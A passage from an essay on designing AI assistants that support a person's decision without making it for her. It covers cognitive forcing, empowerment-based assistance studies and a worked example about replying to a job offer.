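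People also tended to like and trust the system less when they did better on the meals that the AI got wrong, so a company that picks designs by user ratings could drop the ones that protect users most. When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking on the full task, but not people who don't. Both groups did get better at spotting the right ingredient to remove.

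Researchers have since adapted cognitive forcing to text that people write with AI help, for instance in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024). Having people answer first is meant to limit *anchoring*, the tendency of an early suggestion to pull later judgements towards it. Anchoring might matter even more for letters than for meals, since suggested text shifted people's opinions in the autocomplete experiments.

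*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) raises a more basic objection. Cognitive forcing delays the machine's recommendation but still centres on it, and gives people no help with the other options. A tool that met this objection would help the woman examine both staying and going, without telling her which it predicted she would choose.

The meal task also has a correct answer, unlike the job offer. Making the woman answer "accept or decline?" on Monday could push her to decide before she is ready, and she might then defend that decision. She could instead write down what matters to her and what she still needs to find out. If the assistant later shows her a draft, she will have a record of what she thought before reading it.

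### Helping without guessing the goal

All these designs still help the person reach or state a goal. Another line of research tries to help people without inferring their goals at all. The idea is to increase their *empowerment*, a mathematical measure of how much their actions can affect what happens next:

empowerment = maximum of I(actions; later state)

I stands for *mutual information*, which measures how much an observer learns about the resulting state from knowing someone's actions. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. Someone in a locked room can reach one place, which gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If a door opens onto a second place, their empowerment rises to 1 bit.

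*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that controls four doors. A person wants to go through door C, but a robot that tries to infer her goal mistakes it for B and opens only that door. A robot that increases her empowerment opens both B and C. It has no reason to open A, which is too small for her, or D, which leads to the same place as C.

They tested the idea in a simulation where blocks surround a person who is trying to reach an unknown square. An assistant can move the blocks. These are the results when the person starts in the centre of the grid:

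| Assistant's approach | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistant that inferred the person's goal was faster when it had a short list of possible goals that included the right one. Otherwise, it sometimes put a block on the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so neither made progress. The empowerment assistant was slower but always succeeded. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, which seems sensible. A machine could infer the goal when the possibilities are few and well known, and remove obstacles when they aren't.

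Du and colleagues also tested *shared control*, in which a person and a machine steer the same device. Twenty people played Lunar Lander, a hard video game about landing a spacecraft between two flags, with a computer copilot that could not see the flags. One copilot learned only from the landing results. The other also received a reward for keeping the craft easy to steer, which the researchers used as a rough stand-in for empowerment. People landed successfully 17% of the time with the first copilot and 33% with the second.

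Players rated their control at 4.7 out of 7 with the second copilot and 3.6 with the first, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions asked. Players said the better copilot steadied the craft but weakened their control of the left and right thrusters. So a machine can make people more successful while taking over part of what they do. Whether that is a loss depends on the activity, since few people would mind it when parking but a pianist would mind a piano that corrected her timing.

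### From doors to language models

Empowerment is hard to measure when there are too many possible futures to count. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with *effective empowerment*, which measures how much a person's usual actions affect the future, rather than how much the best possible actions could. The assistant learns to estimate this from examples of actions and the situations that followed.

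In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, Myers and colleagues' assistant scored higher in all three kitchens than an assistant that inferred the player's reward. In a cramped kitchen, for instance, it scored 91 against 39. It learned to wait for the player to put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot. However, the player was a program trained to imitate people, and the researchers did not test the assistant with real people.

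They also proved that, over a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees a certain level of average reward. The proof assumes that the person can eventually reach any state and that their possible goals are spread evenly across those states. But real people care much more about some futures than others. Being able to live in any of fifty cities that don't interest her would give the woman more options without helping her much.

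In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code as a programmer types. Their assistant writes the predictable parts and stops where the programmer has a real choice. They used a language model to estimate how likely each continuation in existing programs was, then trained the assistant to suggest the longest continuation whose overall probability stayed above a threshold.

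Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.9, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3, each given what came before. The probability of the whole continuation falls from 0.9 to 0.86, then 0.77, then 0.23. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant suggests the first three pieces and leaves the fourth to the programmer.

Eighteen programmers compared this assistant with an untrained one whose suggestions had a maximum length, and 14 preferred the trained one. The trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, while the untrained one made 333, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of the trained assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The study covered only competition-style programming problems and didn't measure whether people made better choices at the points where the assistant stopped.

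The same method could work well for the job letter. The assistant would fill in "Thank you for offering me the position. I am" and then stop, because the next word might be "delighted" or "sorry". This would save her some typing and leave the decision to her.

But the assistant stops only where the text is hard to predict, which isn't always where the choice matters. Ellis and colleagues gave their probability model only the code so far, not the problem the programmer was solving. If a model were also given the woman's mail, it might assign "delighted" a probability of 0.97, and the assistant would continue without stopping. Ellis and colleagues also suggest that future agents could automatically take actions that a person would predictably take. That would recreate the problem of the perfect copy that accepts the job on Monday. To protect her decision, the designers would need to mark it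 as important, however predictable it was.

### When more options are not wanted

People often want to give up options, which is a problem for empowerment just as it was for Mitelut and colleagues' penalty on lost goals. In an example from Myers and colleagues, a family that has a child can go to far fewer places on holiday, but an assistant should not discourage families from having children for that reason. The same problem arose on a smaller scale in Lunar Lander. When Du and colleagues gave too much weight to keeping the craft easy to steer, the copilot hovered and prevented the player from landing.

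If the system takes a longer view, to account for the different range of futures that having a child opens up, the result depends on how far ahead it looks and which futures it counts as different. The designers have to choose both, and their choices will reflect a view of what matters in life, which is the kind of assumption the method was meant to avoid.

While the woman was undecided, an assistant that kept her options open would help, for example by finding out whether the employer allows people more time. Once she had decided to go, the same policy would get in her way. So the assistant needs to know whether she has decided, even if it never tries to infer what she wants.

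*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant that increases its user's empowerment, or range of options, can reduce a bystander's. If the woman puts off choosing between the two cities until the last moment, her partner can't look for work in either. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an objective that combines many people's power according to explicit principles of fairness. Unlike an assistance game, it doesn't require each person to have a true utility function that the machine could discover. But somebody must still decide how to weigh her freedom against his, and the couple have a better claim to make that decision than their software does.

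### What to do about the job offer

The assistant can put the reply date in the woman's calendar without asking. Suppose an unwanted entry is worth 0.9, because she can delete it in a second, and the other values are those in the first table. Acting is then better than asking at any probability, and better than doing nothing once p exceeds 0.14. Horvitz's rule works well here because she has a simple interest in not missing the date, and the entry doesn't favour either answer. The assistant could also put the offer, the contract and the employer's messages in one folder. It shouldn't add flats in the new city, since that would make accepting the job easier to picture than declining it.

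The assistant should ask before helping with the decision itself. "Would you like help thinking about this?" lets her say no, and if she says yes, the assistant can ask what she wants to know. It might then compare the costs of going and staying, or ask her to write down what worries her about each. If she has already decided to accept and wants a letter, it should ask about details she probably knows but hasn't mentioned, such as whether she could start before September. It doesn't need to ask whether to write "Dear Ms Ortega" or "Dear Maria", because she can easily change that.

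Until she has decided or asked for a draft, the assistant should not write an acceptance, say what it expects her to choose, or contact the employer or the letting agent. These restrictions apply even if its inference is accurate and the draft stays unsent. If she wants drafts to help her think, the assistant can write an acceptance and a refusal of similar length and warmth. She may also ask it to decide for her, in which case it could check once that she means it but should not keep asking.

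Once she has decided, the assistant should do what she says. If she declines after months of complaining about her current job, it may mention the complaints openly, but it should still write the refusal without softening it into a request for more time.

The hardest case comes on Friday afternoon, if she has said nothing and the offer lapses at five. It could be argued that holding back also decides for her, because she will lose the job if nobody replies. The assistant should certainly interrupt her, perhaps more than once. If she can't be reached, asking the employer for another day would leave her free to accept or decline, but it would also show that she is hesitating. On Monday, when the assistant adds the date to her calendar, she could tell it whether to ask for more time if she hasn't replied by four on Friday.
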